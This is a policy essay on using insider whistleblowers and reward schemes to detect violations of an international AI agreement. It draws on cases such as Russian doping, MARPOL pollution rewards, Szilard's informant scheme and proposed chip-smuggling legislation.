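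Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, which was helping athletes avoid the tests it was supposed to enforce. In 2010 he began reporting this to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports organisations fund jointly. He sent it about 200 emails over the following years, but WADA said it lacked the power to investigate in Russia itself. After his wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner who had taken part in the doping, was banned in 2013, she joined him and secretly recorded coaches and athletes.

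A WADA investigator eventually put the couple in touch with the German journalist Hajo Seppelt. The couple left Russia with their young son shortly before Seppelt's documentary appeared in December 2014. WADA then appointed a commission, which confirmed much of their account in November 2015, and the world governing body for athletics suspended Russia within days.

The commission also accused Grigory Rodchenkov, head of the Moscow laboratory that tested athletes' samples, of covering up doping. He resigned and fled to the United States. In May 2016 he told the *New York Times* how his staff had swapped urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. They passed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall to security service officers, who had found a way to open the tamper-proof caps. In a second investigation, the law professor Richard McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes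 had benefited from the wider scheme.

Russia continued to hide evidence even after it lost its place as a team at the 2018 Winter Olympics, where many of its athletes still competed under a neutral name. When WADA finally obtained the Moscow laboratory's data in 2019, it found that someone had deleted and altered records. A court upheld further sanctions but reduced them from the four years WADA had requested to two.

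The Stepanovs went into hiding in the United States. The International Olympic Committee refused to let Yuliya compete at the 2016 Games, citing her own doping. Rodchenkov also lives in hiding, under American protection. Russia has charged him, and his wife and children stayed behind when he fled. Two former heads of the Russian anti-doping agency died within two weeks of each other in February 2016. Their deaths frightened people who knew about the scheme, although nobody has publicly shown foul play.

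WADA opened a formal investigation almost five years after Vitaly first contacted it. It had a willing insider throughout, so the delay came mainly from its limited powers. But one report did lead to another, because once the first investigation had named Rodchenkov, staying silent no longer protected him. In an AI project, a single credible tip might similarly persuade accomplices to talk, because they would expect exposure anyway.

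All these people told journalists, and none received a reward from an inspection agency. Their cases can't show how often such reports succeed, because insiders who secretly told an intelligence service, or whom the police caught first, seldom become famous.

### The Pangu allegations

Staff at a strategically important Chinese AI company have also spoken out. In 2025 a group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's newly released Pangu Pro model with one from its competitor Alibaba. According to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*, the two models' parameters had a correlation of 0.927, whereas similar models rarely exceed 0.7. That suggested Huawei had not trained its model independently. Huawei said it had used open-source work, as is common in the industry.

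An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei then published a long account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The author alleged that one team had repeatedly presented competitors' trained models as its own and had deliberately trained on poor data to disguise their origin. The author said a second team, with less access to computing power, had struggled to train large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips. The author seems to have been proud of the second team's work and hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match those of the American company Nvidia.

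If the author was genuine, this shows that an employee of such a company will sometimes take a serious personal risk over dishonesty about how a model was made. A false declaration under an AI agreement would involve similar dishonesty. The account was detailed enough to narrow down who could have written it.

Reporting a treaty violation would be much more dangerous than making the Pangu accusations. The Pangu author accused Huawei of cheating its competitors and colleagues, and could present this as loyalty to Chinese technology. No foreign government was going to penalize China over it. Outsiders could also examine the model themselves because Huawei had released it. They could not examine a secret training run, so an engineer who reported one would have to supply evidence that the state might treat as secret.

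### Which corporate findings carry over

The verdicts in this table apply to violations that the government ordered or wants to hide. They rest on judgement, since nobody has run these studies inside a state-backed lab.

| Finding from corporate enforcement | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larger rewards bring in more reports without lowering their quality | Partly | Money helps people who can stay hidden or leave, but hardly changes the decision for someone who expects prison |
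| Rewards deter violations | Partly | A state can fear exposure, but what exposure costs it depends on how other states respond |
| Violators' fines can pay for rewards | Fails | The government will not fine itself, and outsiders may be unable to collect |
| Moral concern is the most common motive | Partly | Conscience still matters, but loyalty to the country may pull against it |
| Money does little to displace moral motives | Partly | Someone who would take money for exposing fraud may refuse to be paid by a foreign body for exposing their country |
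| Legal bans on retaliation change employers' behaviour | Fails | The ban needs police, prosecutors and judges who will act against the government |
| People report more when they have less to lose | Partly | The direction should hold, but the measured effect concerns lost jobs |
| Hiding who reported brings out more reports | Carries over | The need is greater, though secrecy is harder to achieve under surveillance and in small teams |
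| Protection for anyone who reports invites false reports | Carries over | A visa is worth more than job security, and rival states have their own reasons to plant stories |
| An open channel attracts many worthless tips | Carries over | Sending a tip is still cheap |
| Internal reporting can fix a problem early | Fails | The people receiving the report may have ordered the violation |
| A second witness can make each insider less likely to speak | Partly | Fear gives people another reason to leave it to someone else, but no experiment has tested this under such threats |

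The conclusion about deterrence is the most debatable. The companies that Berger and Lee studied faced fines and lawsuits if an employee exposed accounting fraud. A government considering a secret training run might fear something worse, such as a rival abandoning the agreement and racing ahead, and that could deter it more than any fine would. However, Russia had already lost its place at the Olympics when someone altered the laboratory's data. A state that has invested in a violation may respond to the risk of exposure by hiding the violation better.

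The findings on secrecy apply best when the government backs the lab, because they do not depend on a friendly court. In Bangladesh, workers reported more harassment when a recorded answer could not identify them. People with more to fear should value that protection more. An agreement's designers would therefore do better to fund secure channels before larger rewards.

### Fewer and more loyal insiders

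A state can also screen the people who learn about a violation and divide up their work, so Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, summarising Harack and colleagues, adds that a state can intimidate potential whistleblowers, which limits the value of these programmes in national security.

However, large AI projects need many people, so even a very loyal workforce might include someone who reports a violation. If screening cut each insider's chance of reporting to 0.1% over the life of a project, a team of 1,254, the number of contributors to Google DeepMind's Gemini, would still have about a 71% chance of producing at least one tip. A team of 287, the number of contributors to GPT-4, would have about a 25% chance. If only one in ten members of the larger team knew enough to recognise a violation, its chance would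 fall to about 12%.

Shared fear of the police would lower these figures, while guards, builders and suppliers who knew of the project would raise them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a check on both arguments. In 1975 the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning such weapons, and it secretly expanded its work on them through an organisation called Biopreparat, which employed roughly 30,000 people at its peak. Western intelligence had suspicions, but no senior insider revealed the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

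One such report in 14 years from 30,000 people is about 2 per million people per year, close to Grimes's estimate for the PRISM surveillance programme. If only 1% of the staff understood what the programme was for, the rate among those who did was about 2 per 10,000 per year. Either way, employing so many people did not lead to a quick report. Pasechnik's information was still valuable in 1989 because the institutes and production plants had not moved. However, the developer of a prohibited AI model could copy it to another site before anyone defected.

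## Paying people who report treaty violations from abroad

A government that secretly breaks an AI agreement is unlikely to reward the engineer who exposes it, so the money has to come from another state or an international body. The closest working example is paying people who report pollution at sea.

MARPOL, the main international treaty against pollution from ships, requires crews to clean oily waste water before discharging it and to log each discharge in an official record book. The treaty offers no rewards, but the American law that implements it, the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships of 1980, does. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations*, a court may pay up to half of the fine to whoever gave the information that led to the conviction. Foreign crew members on foreign ships are also eligible if the ship enters American waters or an American port.

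### One case from tip to payment

In August 2013 Christopher Keays, a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess*, found that colleagues were using a "magic pipe", a removable pipe that carries waste overboard without passing through the cleaning equipment. The trade publication TTG and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping* describe what happened:

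1. On 23 August the crew dumped about 4,200 gallons of oily waste some 23 miles off the English coast. They ran clean seawater through the monitoring equipment at the same time, which created a false record of a legal discharge.
2. Keays photographed the pipe, along with computers showing the false readings. He resigned when the ship docked in Southampton and gave his evidence to the British coastguard agency.
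3. British officials inspected the ship and passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard, which inspected it again when it reached New York on 14 September. Senior engineers had taken the pipe apart and told the crew to lie, and some of them lied at both inspections.
4. Investigators found that the ship had been making illegal discharges since 2005 and that four sister ships had also broken the rules.
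5. The company pleaded guilty. In 2017 a judge in Miami imposed a $40 million penalty, the largest ever for deliberate pollution from ships, and awarded Keays $1 million.

Keays told one government about pollution near its coast, and a court in another country paid him more than three years later. American prosecutors usually have no power over dumping outside American waters. They instead charge crews with keeping false records or lying to inspectors, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. When a ship dumps waste in mid-ocean, the crime under American law can therefore occur weeks later, when an officer presents the false record book in port.

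### How often crews report and what they earn

The National Whistleblower Center's *The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships* analyses 100 prosecutions from 1993 to 2017 and credits whistleblowers with 76% of the successful cases. Courts awarded 205 people about $33 million, an average of roughly $160,000 each, and the average award was 28.8% of the money collected. The center campaigns for whistleblowers, but the Department of Justice has also said that more than half of its prosecutions over oily waste began with a whistleblower, according to Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012), which is critical of the awards.

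The table shows five awards. The figures come from the Department of Justice, the Center for Public Integrity and *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*, a list kept by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| Ship or company | Total penalty | Total award | People | Award as share of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas Shipholding Group, 2007 | $37 million | $5.25 million | 12 | 14% |
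| *Theotokos*, 2009 | $2.8 million | $540,000 | 9 | 19% |
| *Iorana*, 2010 | $4 million | $500,000 | 4 | 12.5% |
| *Caribbean Princess*, 2017 | $40 million | $1 million | 1 | 2.5% |
| DWM, 2021 | $2 million | $450,000 | 3 | 22.5% |

All five shares are below the 28.8% average, so the best-publicised cases are not typical. The shares also vary a lot because the law sets a maximum but no minimum, and each judge decides what to award. Someone deciding whether to report can't closely predict the reward.

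The sums are still large for the people who receive them. If an engine-room hand earns $20,000 a year, the average award is worth eight years' pay. The same award would be worth about 15 weeks' pay to an Anthropic engineer earning the median. An award worth eight years of that engineer's pay would be $4.5 million.

Crew members may need the money, because reporting can end a career at sea. In 2009 a lawyer for several whistleblowers told an American court that they could no longer find work as merchant seamen. In March 2021 a crew member of the *Gannet Bulker* used social media to tell the Coast Guard that the ship had pumped oily water overboard near New Orleans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Waste into U.S. Waters*, the ship's management company admitted that the crew knew who the whistleblower was and retaliated, and that senior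 officers backdated personnel evaluations to discredit the whistleblower. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al* (2026) dates the $1.75 million fine to October 2025, so a court could not have paid a share of it until more than four and a half years after the tip.

The 76% figure shows that the United States depends on crew reports, but not how many of those reports were prompted by rewards. The crew member who reported the *Iorana* passed an inspector a note that said "we must protect our environment and our marine lives". Nobody knows how many crews see illegal dumping and don't report it. John Cruden, a former senior official at the Department of Justice, told the Center for Public Integrity that prosecutors were probably seeing only part of the problem.

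### Waiting for an American port

Shipping companies complain that the awards encourage crews to let pollution continue until they reach the United States. Maritime Professional describes whistleblowers who collected photographs and videos for months. In one Texas case, a crew member gave the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs days after signing a company form that said he knew of no violations. The government asked for a $500,000 award, but the court reduced it to $200,000 after the company objected. In a Maryland case, the ship's operator pointed out that the whistleblower had said nothing for eight months, during which the ship visited 16 ports and company superintendents came aboard four times.

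Michael Chalos, a lawyer for shipowners, told the Center for Public Integrity that companies spend heavily on compliance but "can't outbid the government". In Raanan (2022), *Reliance on whistleblowers weighs on US vessel pollution cases*, another shipping lawyer, George Chalos, asks how many reports come from greed or spite. Raanan adds that an investigation can cause long delays for a ship, and that the owner may never recover the cost even if a court acquits the owner. A false tip about an AI lab could do similar damage if inspectors had to stop the lab's computers.

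The complaint that crew members delay reporting to collect a reward is plausible, but it comes mostly from companies and their lawyers, and nobody has counted how many do so. Some have other reasons to wait. A sailor who accuses the chief engineer in mid-ocean has to keep living with him, and most other countries offer no comparable reward. Internal reports also don't always work. One engineer at Overseas Shipholding Group contacted the Coast Guard on his way back to the Philippines, after alleging wrongdoing at the company. *Ship Manager Fined $2M for MARPOL Offense After Crew Provides Evidence* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes a case in which crew members first told the manager, and another later took evidence to the Coast Guard.

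Keays reported at the next port rather than waiting for New York, and the American court still rewarded him. An AI programme could likewise pay for a tip no matter which member state or office received it first. It could not remove the main reason for delay, which is that an engineer in a dangerous country will often want to leave before reporting.

### What a state-backed lab brings into port

The American scheme works because the ship brings almost everything the government needs, including the pipe, the record book and the witnesses, to a place where the Coast Guard can board. The owner wants to get its ship back and keep trading, so it has good reason to pay the fine. Captain David Fish, who headed the Coast Guard's investigations office, called the threat of losing access to American ports "a big hammer". The company that managed the *Theotokos* lost that access for all 20 of its ships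 for three years.

A data centre stays in its own country, but a lab may have people, money or business abroad that other states can reach.

| In a ship case | Nearest equivalent for a state-backed lab | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and witnesses on board | What a departing employee knows or carries; models the lab releases abroad | The chips and their records stay behind |
| A false record book presented in port | A false declaration sent to the verification body | The people who signed it may be officials with immunity |
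| A ship that the authorities can hold until the owner pays | The lab's foreign subsidiaries, bank accounts and sales | A secret military project may have none, and courts can rarely seize another government's property |
| A ban from American ports | A ban on selling the lab chips, chipmaking machines or cloud services | Does little to a country that makes its own |

Member states could fund rewards by fining labs that sell in their markets. Suppose they agree to fine any lab that files a false declaration 3% of its sales there. A lab with $4 billion in those sales would owe $120 million, and a whistleblower with a 20% share would get $24 million. The members could block further sales until the lab paid. They could also make the false declaration an offence under their own laws, much as the United States does with ships' false oil record books. They would not need authority over the data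 centre itself to do this.

None of this would reach a secret military project with no foreign business. MARPOL has a similar gap, because it exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. MARPOL cases in American courts are evidence that rewards can work across borders against companies, but nobody has tested such a scheme on a government that was the polluter.

### The American reward for smuggled atomic bombs

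The United States has offered money for information on secret weapons since 1955, when Congress passed what is now the Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act. According to the U.S. Code's *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Information Rewards*, the Act pays up to $500,000 for original information about illegal atomic weapons or the material used to make them. In 1955, $500,000 was worth about $6 million in today's money.

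The act also allows a foreign informant and their immediate family to become permanent US residents, even if they would not normally qualify under immigration law. The secretary of state, the attorney general and the head of US intelligence must first jointly decide that admitting the informant is in the public interest.

The offer originally covered only weapons or material that someone brought into the United States, made there or acquired there, along with attempts to do so. In 1974, Congress added illegal exports from the United States. A Soviet engineer who revealed a secret bomb factory in Siberia would have earned nothing under the act unless the bombs were bound for the United States. An AI law with the same scope would cover chips smuggled out of the United States, but not a prohibited training run in another country.

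The act also guarantees very little in advance. The attorney general decides whether to pay and how much, and the president must approve any reward of $50,000 or more. Someone deciding whether to risk prison at home would have to trust these officials to pay generously later. The act is an example of what a government was willing to offer, but no payment under it is well known, so it isn't evidence that such offers work.

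### Szilard's scheme

The physicist Leo Szilard, who helped start the American atomic bomb project and later campaigned for arms control, proposed that the accused government should pay the reward. He presented the idea in a satirical story published in 1961, in which Russian scientists at a disarmament conference suggest how their country could convince others that it wasn't hiding bombs.

Their government would announce that it wanted the disarmament agreement to last, and that any secret violation must be the work of overzealous subordinates. It would tell citizens, and scientists and engineers in particular, that they had a patriotic duty to report violations to an international commission. The rest of the scheme works as follows:

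1. The commission opens offices in every Russian city. An informant can walk into one with the whole family and make a statement.
2. If the commission judges that the information reveals a violation, the Russian government immediately deposits $1 million with it, worth more than $10 million today.
3. The government gets the money back if the information turns out to be false, but it has to prove this.
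4. The informant may leave the country with the family. Informants who stay must report to the commission every six months, to show that nobody has arrested or shot them, and they receive an instalment of the reward each time.
5. Arresting or shooting an informant is itself a violation, and anyone who reports it earns another $1 million.

No government has tried this, but the incentives are well designed. The government deposits the reward money with the commission in advance, so it can't delay payment until people lose interest, and it saves nothing by arresting an informant. Every police officer and prison guard who knows about such an arrest also has a reason to report it.

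The public announcement may be more valuable than the money. A million dollars would not deter a state from cheating, but an engineer who has heard the head of government call reporting a patriotic duty can feel less like a traitor, which raises *m*, the moral and social value of reporting in the decision rule. A government that was secretly cheating could make the same speech, but it would then have to tell the staff on the secret project to ignore it, and they would learn that the deception came from the top.

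The burden of proof is the weakest part of the scheme. A government can prove that a building holds no secret data centre by letting inspectors in, which is what the other states want. But it may have good reasons to keep them out of a missile base, and it can't prove that there is no secret data centre anywhere in the country. People could exploit this by inventing violations. If the commission believed 5% of invented stories and the government could disprove 80% of those, an invented story would earn $10,000 on average. Many people would try that, especially if they also wanted to emigrate.

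Insiders could also create a violation in order to report it. Keeping the reward below the fine would not stop them, because the government pays the fine and they lose nothing unless it punishes them separately. For example, three engineers could train a small prohibited model, have one of them report it, and split the reward. The rules would have to deny payment to anyone who planned the violation, though an amnesty could still encourage them to talk.

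A visit every six months shows only that an informant is alive and free on that day. The government could still have fired the informant's brother or refused their child a university place. An AI agreement could treat such harm to relatives as a violation too, though it would be much harder to prove than an arrest. Protection also gets weaker after the last instalment is paid.

Szilard also saw that while countries kept some rockets, informants could reveal their locations, which were legitimate secrets. In the story, the agreement addresses this by marking the permitted rockets and sending international inspectors along with them. An informant then knows that an unmarked rocket is illegal, and the government may check informants' reports to make sure they do not reveal where the legal rockets are.

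Marking declared data centres would help AI whistleblowers in the same way. If each one displayed a seal from the verification body, a guard or electrician would know that if a building full of chips had no seal, it was probably a violation. But letting the government check whistleblowers' messages would be a mistake, because it would learn who had sent them.

### Rewards for Justice and chip smuggling

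Rewards for Justice, a US State Department programme that began in 1984, shows that a government can pay people abroad without collecting a fine. It mainly pays for information about terrorism, but also covers some hostile cyberattacks and the finances of groups that help North Korea's weapons programmes. The department says it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people, an average of about $2 million each. The money comes from the department's budget. The programme accepts tips over encrypted channels, and can keep recipients' names secret and help them relocate.

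These features would suit AI whistleblowers, but the programme gives little evidence on what makes people report. Outsiders cannot usually check who received the money or what their information achieved. The United States can also act alone on a tip about where a terrorist leader is hiding, whereas a tip about a secret training run may only lead to a dispute between governments.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill in the US Congress, is closer to the subject of AI agreements. It would reward people who tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, about illegal exports. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2026) singles out the diversion of advanced AI chips.

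The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act follows the SEC's model and would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty, as well as offer them confidentiality and protection from retaliation, according to Lawfare. Under a version introduced in the House of Representatives, foreigners could collect rewards, provided their information led to a fine of more than $1 million (PolicyRisk, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The bureau would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible and would have to keep the whistleblower informed (IAPS, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*). Violators' penalties would go into the fund that pays the rewards.

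The rewards could be large. Lawfare mentions several reported smuggling cases from 2024 that each involved shipments worth more than $100 million. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the goods, so a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20–60 million. This assumes the government can collect the fine, but a smuggler working through a shell company in Singapore may have nothing left to seize by the time of the judgment.

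Senator Mark Warner's office announced in May that the Senate had passed the bill unanimously (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and the House does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

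In December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says the hearings did not establish how many chips were involved. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. If chips did go to China, warehouse staff, shipping agents or accountants may well know how many.

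The bill would enforce American export controls rather than a treaty, but it could still help to verify one. A hidden data centre needs undeclared chips, and the people who divert them would often be outside the inspected state, where reporting is safer. If the bill becomes law, its first few years should also provide evidence, now missing, on whether large rewards bring in reports from other countries about AI hardware.

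### Paying when nobody can collect a fine

The simplest source of money for rewards is a standing fund. Members would pay into it when the agreement takes effect, in proportion to the computing power they declare. To pay $20 million a year in rewards indefinitely, a fund earning 4% after inflation would need $500 million, which is much less than a large AI data centre costs.

The programme could publish a fixed scale of rewards, perhaps $5 million for reporting a serious false declaration and $20 million for reporting a hidden data centre. Employees would then know what to expect, unlike sailors whose rewards depend on a judge's discretion. Officials would also find it harder to refuse payment for political reasons.

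A fixed reward scale ignores how much a particular person stands to lose. A reward of $5 million might be far too little for a senior researcher who knows about a false declaration and more than enough for a guard at a hidden data centre. The programme could instead pay a basic sum for the violation and add compensation for lost income. A fixed scale can also encourage people to wait. An engineer who expects a small prohibited run to become a large one might hold back the tip until it qualifies for more money. Basing the reward on the size of run the lab was planning, where documents show this, would remove that incentive.

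The programme then has to choose when to pay. A whistleblower who has just fled needs a lawyer and somewhere to live, but proving the violation may take years. The programme could pay part of the reward when the whistleblower arrives and the rest once inspectors confirm the violation.

Suppose that 20 people a year arrive with credible tips, that inspectors confirm six of them, and that the reward for each confirmed tip is $10 million. Paying only on confirmation costs $60 million a year. If everyone receives $500,000 of the reward on arrival, payments to the 14 people with unconfirmed tips add $7 million, or about 12%. Some of those 14 will be honest people whose evidence the state destroyed, and who would otherwise receive nothing.

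Early payment also attracts liars. If an invented story has a 10% chance of passing the first check, a lump sum of $500,000 makes it worth $50,000 on average. With support of $10,000 a month instead, the same story is worth only $6,000 if investigators take six months to expose a typical liar, and the support would still cover an honest whistleblower's rent.

If the programme pays the rest only after inspectors confirm the violation, the inspected state can block the payment by refusing to let them in. The programme could therefore release part of the money if the state refuses an inspection that the agreement requires. But this would again tempt people to lie, since anyone could name a military base that no government would open. I would release only a small part, and only if the whistleblower could prove that they had worked at the site.

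The programme could pay most of a large reward as a pension. At a 4% return, $9.5 million would provide $380,000 a year. A pension could continue for a surviving spouse or child, which matters to someone who fears assassination. The programme could also stop the payments if the tip turned out to be a forgery, whereas a lump sum would be hard to recover.

But a pension depends on the institution that pays it, and an AI agreement might collapse within a few years, perhaps because of the violation that the whistleblower exposed. The programme should therefore buy the pension from an insurer, or put the money in a separate trust, on the day it grants the reward. Regular payments could also reveal where the whistleblower lives, so they would have to pass through an account in another name. Some whistleblowers will need cash straight away, for example to get relatives out of the country, so a pension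 should not replace the whole lump sum.

### When a reward looks like payment for spying

Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, sold military secrets to the CIA from 1979 until his arrest in 1985. The CIA held much of his pay in the West because he could not spend that much without attracting attention. The Soviet Union executed him in 1986, before he could use the money held for him.

Tolkachev was a spy, and the designs he sold did not reveal a treaty violation. A government that wanted to discredit an AI whistleblower would try to portray them as a spy too, and a payment from a rival state would help it do so.

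Payment could put whistleblowers in greater legal danger. A British engineer who took a rival government's money would find it hard to claim to have helped only an international agency. A Chinese employee who reported smuggled chips and collected an American reward could face an espionage charge at home, even though the report concerned a breach of American law.

Payment from a rival country also makes an engineer's tip less persuasive. Other members of the agreement would have to consider whether the rival had paid for a true report or asked for a false one, and the engineer's colleagues might wonder too.

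Ship crews rarely face this suspicion, because a cargo ship's record book is not a state secret and the country whose flag the ship flies has usually joined the same treaty. An AI agreement could reproduce some of these conditions. The money should come from a fund to which every member contributes, including the accused state, and the scale of rewards should be public before anyone reports. The programme should pay only for evidence of a violation, and refuse model weights, source code or military plans even when someone offers them for free. Otherwise an intelligence service could use the programme to buy secrets under cover of the agreement.

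Accepting a payment from the verification body could be a crime in the whistleblower's own country, so the agreement should require each member to pass a law that lets its citizens accept these rewards. If a state objected to such a law during the negotiations, the others would have an early reason to doubt its promises.

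## Treaty protection, asylum and relocation

In March 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* revealed that the German army was secretly building an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Germany was then a democracy and had ratified the treaty. Its supreme court nevertheless convicted the writer, Walter Kreiser, and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, of betraying military secrets, and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled to France, but Ossietzky went to prison and later won the Nobel Peace Prize while the Nazis were holding him prisoner. In 1992 Germany's highest criminal court refused to reopen the case.

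The treaty bound the German state but did not protect Germans who exposed a breach. Whistleblowers under an AI agreement would be in the same position unless the agreement required every member to make reporting breaches lawful. Arms-control writers have proposed such clauses since the 1950s.

### Inspection by the people

In the 1950s the United States had no spy satellites and little hope of getting inspectors into Soviet factories. Some American researchers suggested looking for people who knew about a violation instead of the weapons themselves. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed seeking violations "in people, not in places". Bansak (2012) traces this "non-physical inspection" to the debates over a nuclear test ban and general disarmament.

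Lewis Bohn of RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, and Seymour Melman of Columbia University developed the idea independently. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) estimated that secretly making 200 to 400 long-range missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Thousands of people would have to keep quiet, and one defector could expose the project. An AI project has far fewer potential defectors, since the published list of contributors to GPT-4 has only 287 names.

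Melman wanted disarmament treaties to make reporting a legal duty, and to give the inspectors radio and television time to explain it. People would send their reports by ordinary post. The inspectors would constantly mail themselves test letters from all over the country, so that missing or opened letters would reveal tampering. Bohn wanted every government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors. Failing to publicise this law would be a major violation.

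The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included protection for informants in a draft treaty. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes their 1958 book, *World Peace through World Law*, as a minimal plan for world government that would abolish war by amending the United Nations Charter. Under their clause, anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it at once to a UN inspection service. No nation could penalise an informant, directly or indirectly. The General Assembly would make rules on rewards for informants and on asylum for them and their families, but the clause does not explain how an informant would get out of the country.

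Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, saw this as a serious weakness, because it was hard to imagine anyone delivering a reward, or protecting an informant's right to travel, against the wishes of a hostile government. Portnoy also doubted that a legal duty to report violations would achieve much, because people whose government orders them both to report violations and to commit one will probably do nothing. Portnoy put more hope in a public campaign to persuade people that the treaty served their own country, which would also make it harder for a cheating government to keep its staff's cooperation.

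The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project on moral grounds, revived the idea after the Cold War as "societal verification". In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make reporting violations both a right and a civic duty, and require each member to write this into its own law. Reporting a violation to an international body would then no longer be treason. Rotblat was wary of rewards, which might encourage false reports, and wanted inspectors to disregard anonymous reports. Disregarding them would be a mistake for AI, since it would shut out the staff of state-backed labs who most need anonymity.

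Governments have shown little interest in the idea. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), American worries about spying helped to sideline it during the Cold War. Supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it. The nuclear-armed states had boycotted the talks, so these negotiators represented governments that had no nuclear weapons to hide.

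The term "societal verification" has changed its meaning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, produced *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) after consulting officials from four Western governments. The report applies the term mainly to analysing satellite images, social media and other public data, an approach that expressly does not rely on asking citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies".

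### What people said they would do

Rotblat's evidence that enough people would report their own government was a poll that the sociologist William Evan designed for Melman's book. Interviewers questioned people in six countries in March 1958. The table gives the share who answered yes.

| Country | People questioned | Favour a world body to inspect for secret nuclear weapons and missiles | Favour making it everyone's duty to report secret attempts to make them | Would report such an attempt themselves |
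|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Across the six countries, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would report, compared with 69% of everyone else. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group. But the poll included only 51 of them, so the true share could be from about 72% to 92%, even if those 51 were typical of their professions.

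The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Interviewers asked what people would do if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly making forbidden weapons. They did not say that this someone was the government, or that reporting might lead to prison. Evan expected support to fall as the questions became more personal, but among Americans it rose. Many Americans said that citizens should obey the law, while some opponents of the inspection body said that the Russians could not be trusted. Respondents seem to have imagined turning in a criminal rather than revealing an American state secret to foreigners.

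Evan warned that answers to such a new and hypothetical question might not predict behaviour. Melman replied that half the stated support would still be massive. Grimes's highest estimate for people who knew actual government secrets was far below even that, at about 2.5 leaks per 10,000 people per year, though those people lacked the legal protection the poll asked its respondents to imagine.

All six countries were democracies. Melman had no data from the Soviet Union and thought a poll there would be almost impossible to interpret, because people could not safely criticise the government. He expected inspectors in such countries to get little help from the public, though their presence might gradually change that. A poll of AI engineers today calls for the same caution. An engineer in Beijing may say no out of fear of the interviewer. A yes from an engineer in San Francisco also needs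 caution, because that engineer has not yet faced the threat of prosecution.

### Two draft treaties

In 1996 several groups of lawyers, doctors, scientists and engineers began drafting the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. Weiss, one of the drafters, explains in *Taking the Law Seriously* (2011) that they wanted to show such a treaty was feasible, not to produce a final text. Square brackets mark passages on which the drafters disagreed or offered alternatives. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted the revised version to the UN, which circulated it in *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives* (2008), but states have never negotiated on it.

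The closest equivalent for AI is Article X of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and others who in good faith give credible information about a violation, such as concealed chips or a false declaration. It would also cover their relatives and close associates. No government has adopted this draft either.

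The table sets out the main duties. The last column is an assessment of what would happen in practice.

| Duty | Who must act, and when | If the inspected state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Report violations despite secrecy laws and employment contracts (Model Convention) | Anyone who knows of a violation; no deadline | Its courts may still apply the secrecy laws |
| Do not arrest or prosecute people for reporting (both drafts) | The state's police and prosecutors, from the moment of the report | The whistleblower stays in custody while other members protest |
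| Let whistleblowers appeal against national rulings (Model Convention) | The whistleblower, within a number of months that the drafters left blank; the treaty's agency then makes the final decision | The agency can overrule the court but cannot open the prison |
| Treat agreements to stay silent as void (AI draft) | Courts, when an employer tries to enforce one | The agreement may still bind people at home |
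| Keep the whistleblower's identity secret (AI draft; bracketed in the Model Convention) | The agency and anyone else who knows it, from first contact | The agency can still keep its own files secret |
| Grant asylum (both drafts) | All other members, once the person is in danger under the Model Convention; the AI draft names no trigger | Asylum still works for anyone who has already left |
| Provide travel papers and safe transit (AI draft) | Members, when the person needs to travel | Border guards can ignore the papers |
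| Pay for important information (Model Convention, in brackets) | The agency's executive council, if it chooses | The agency can pay into an account abroad |

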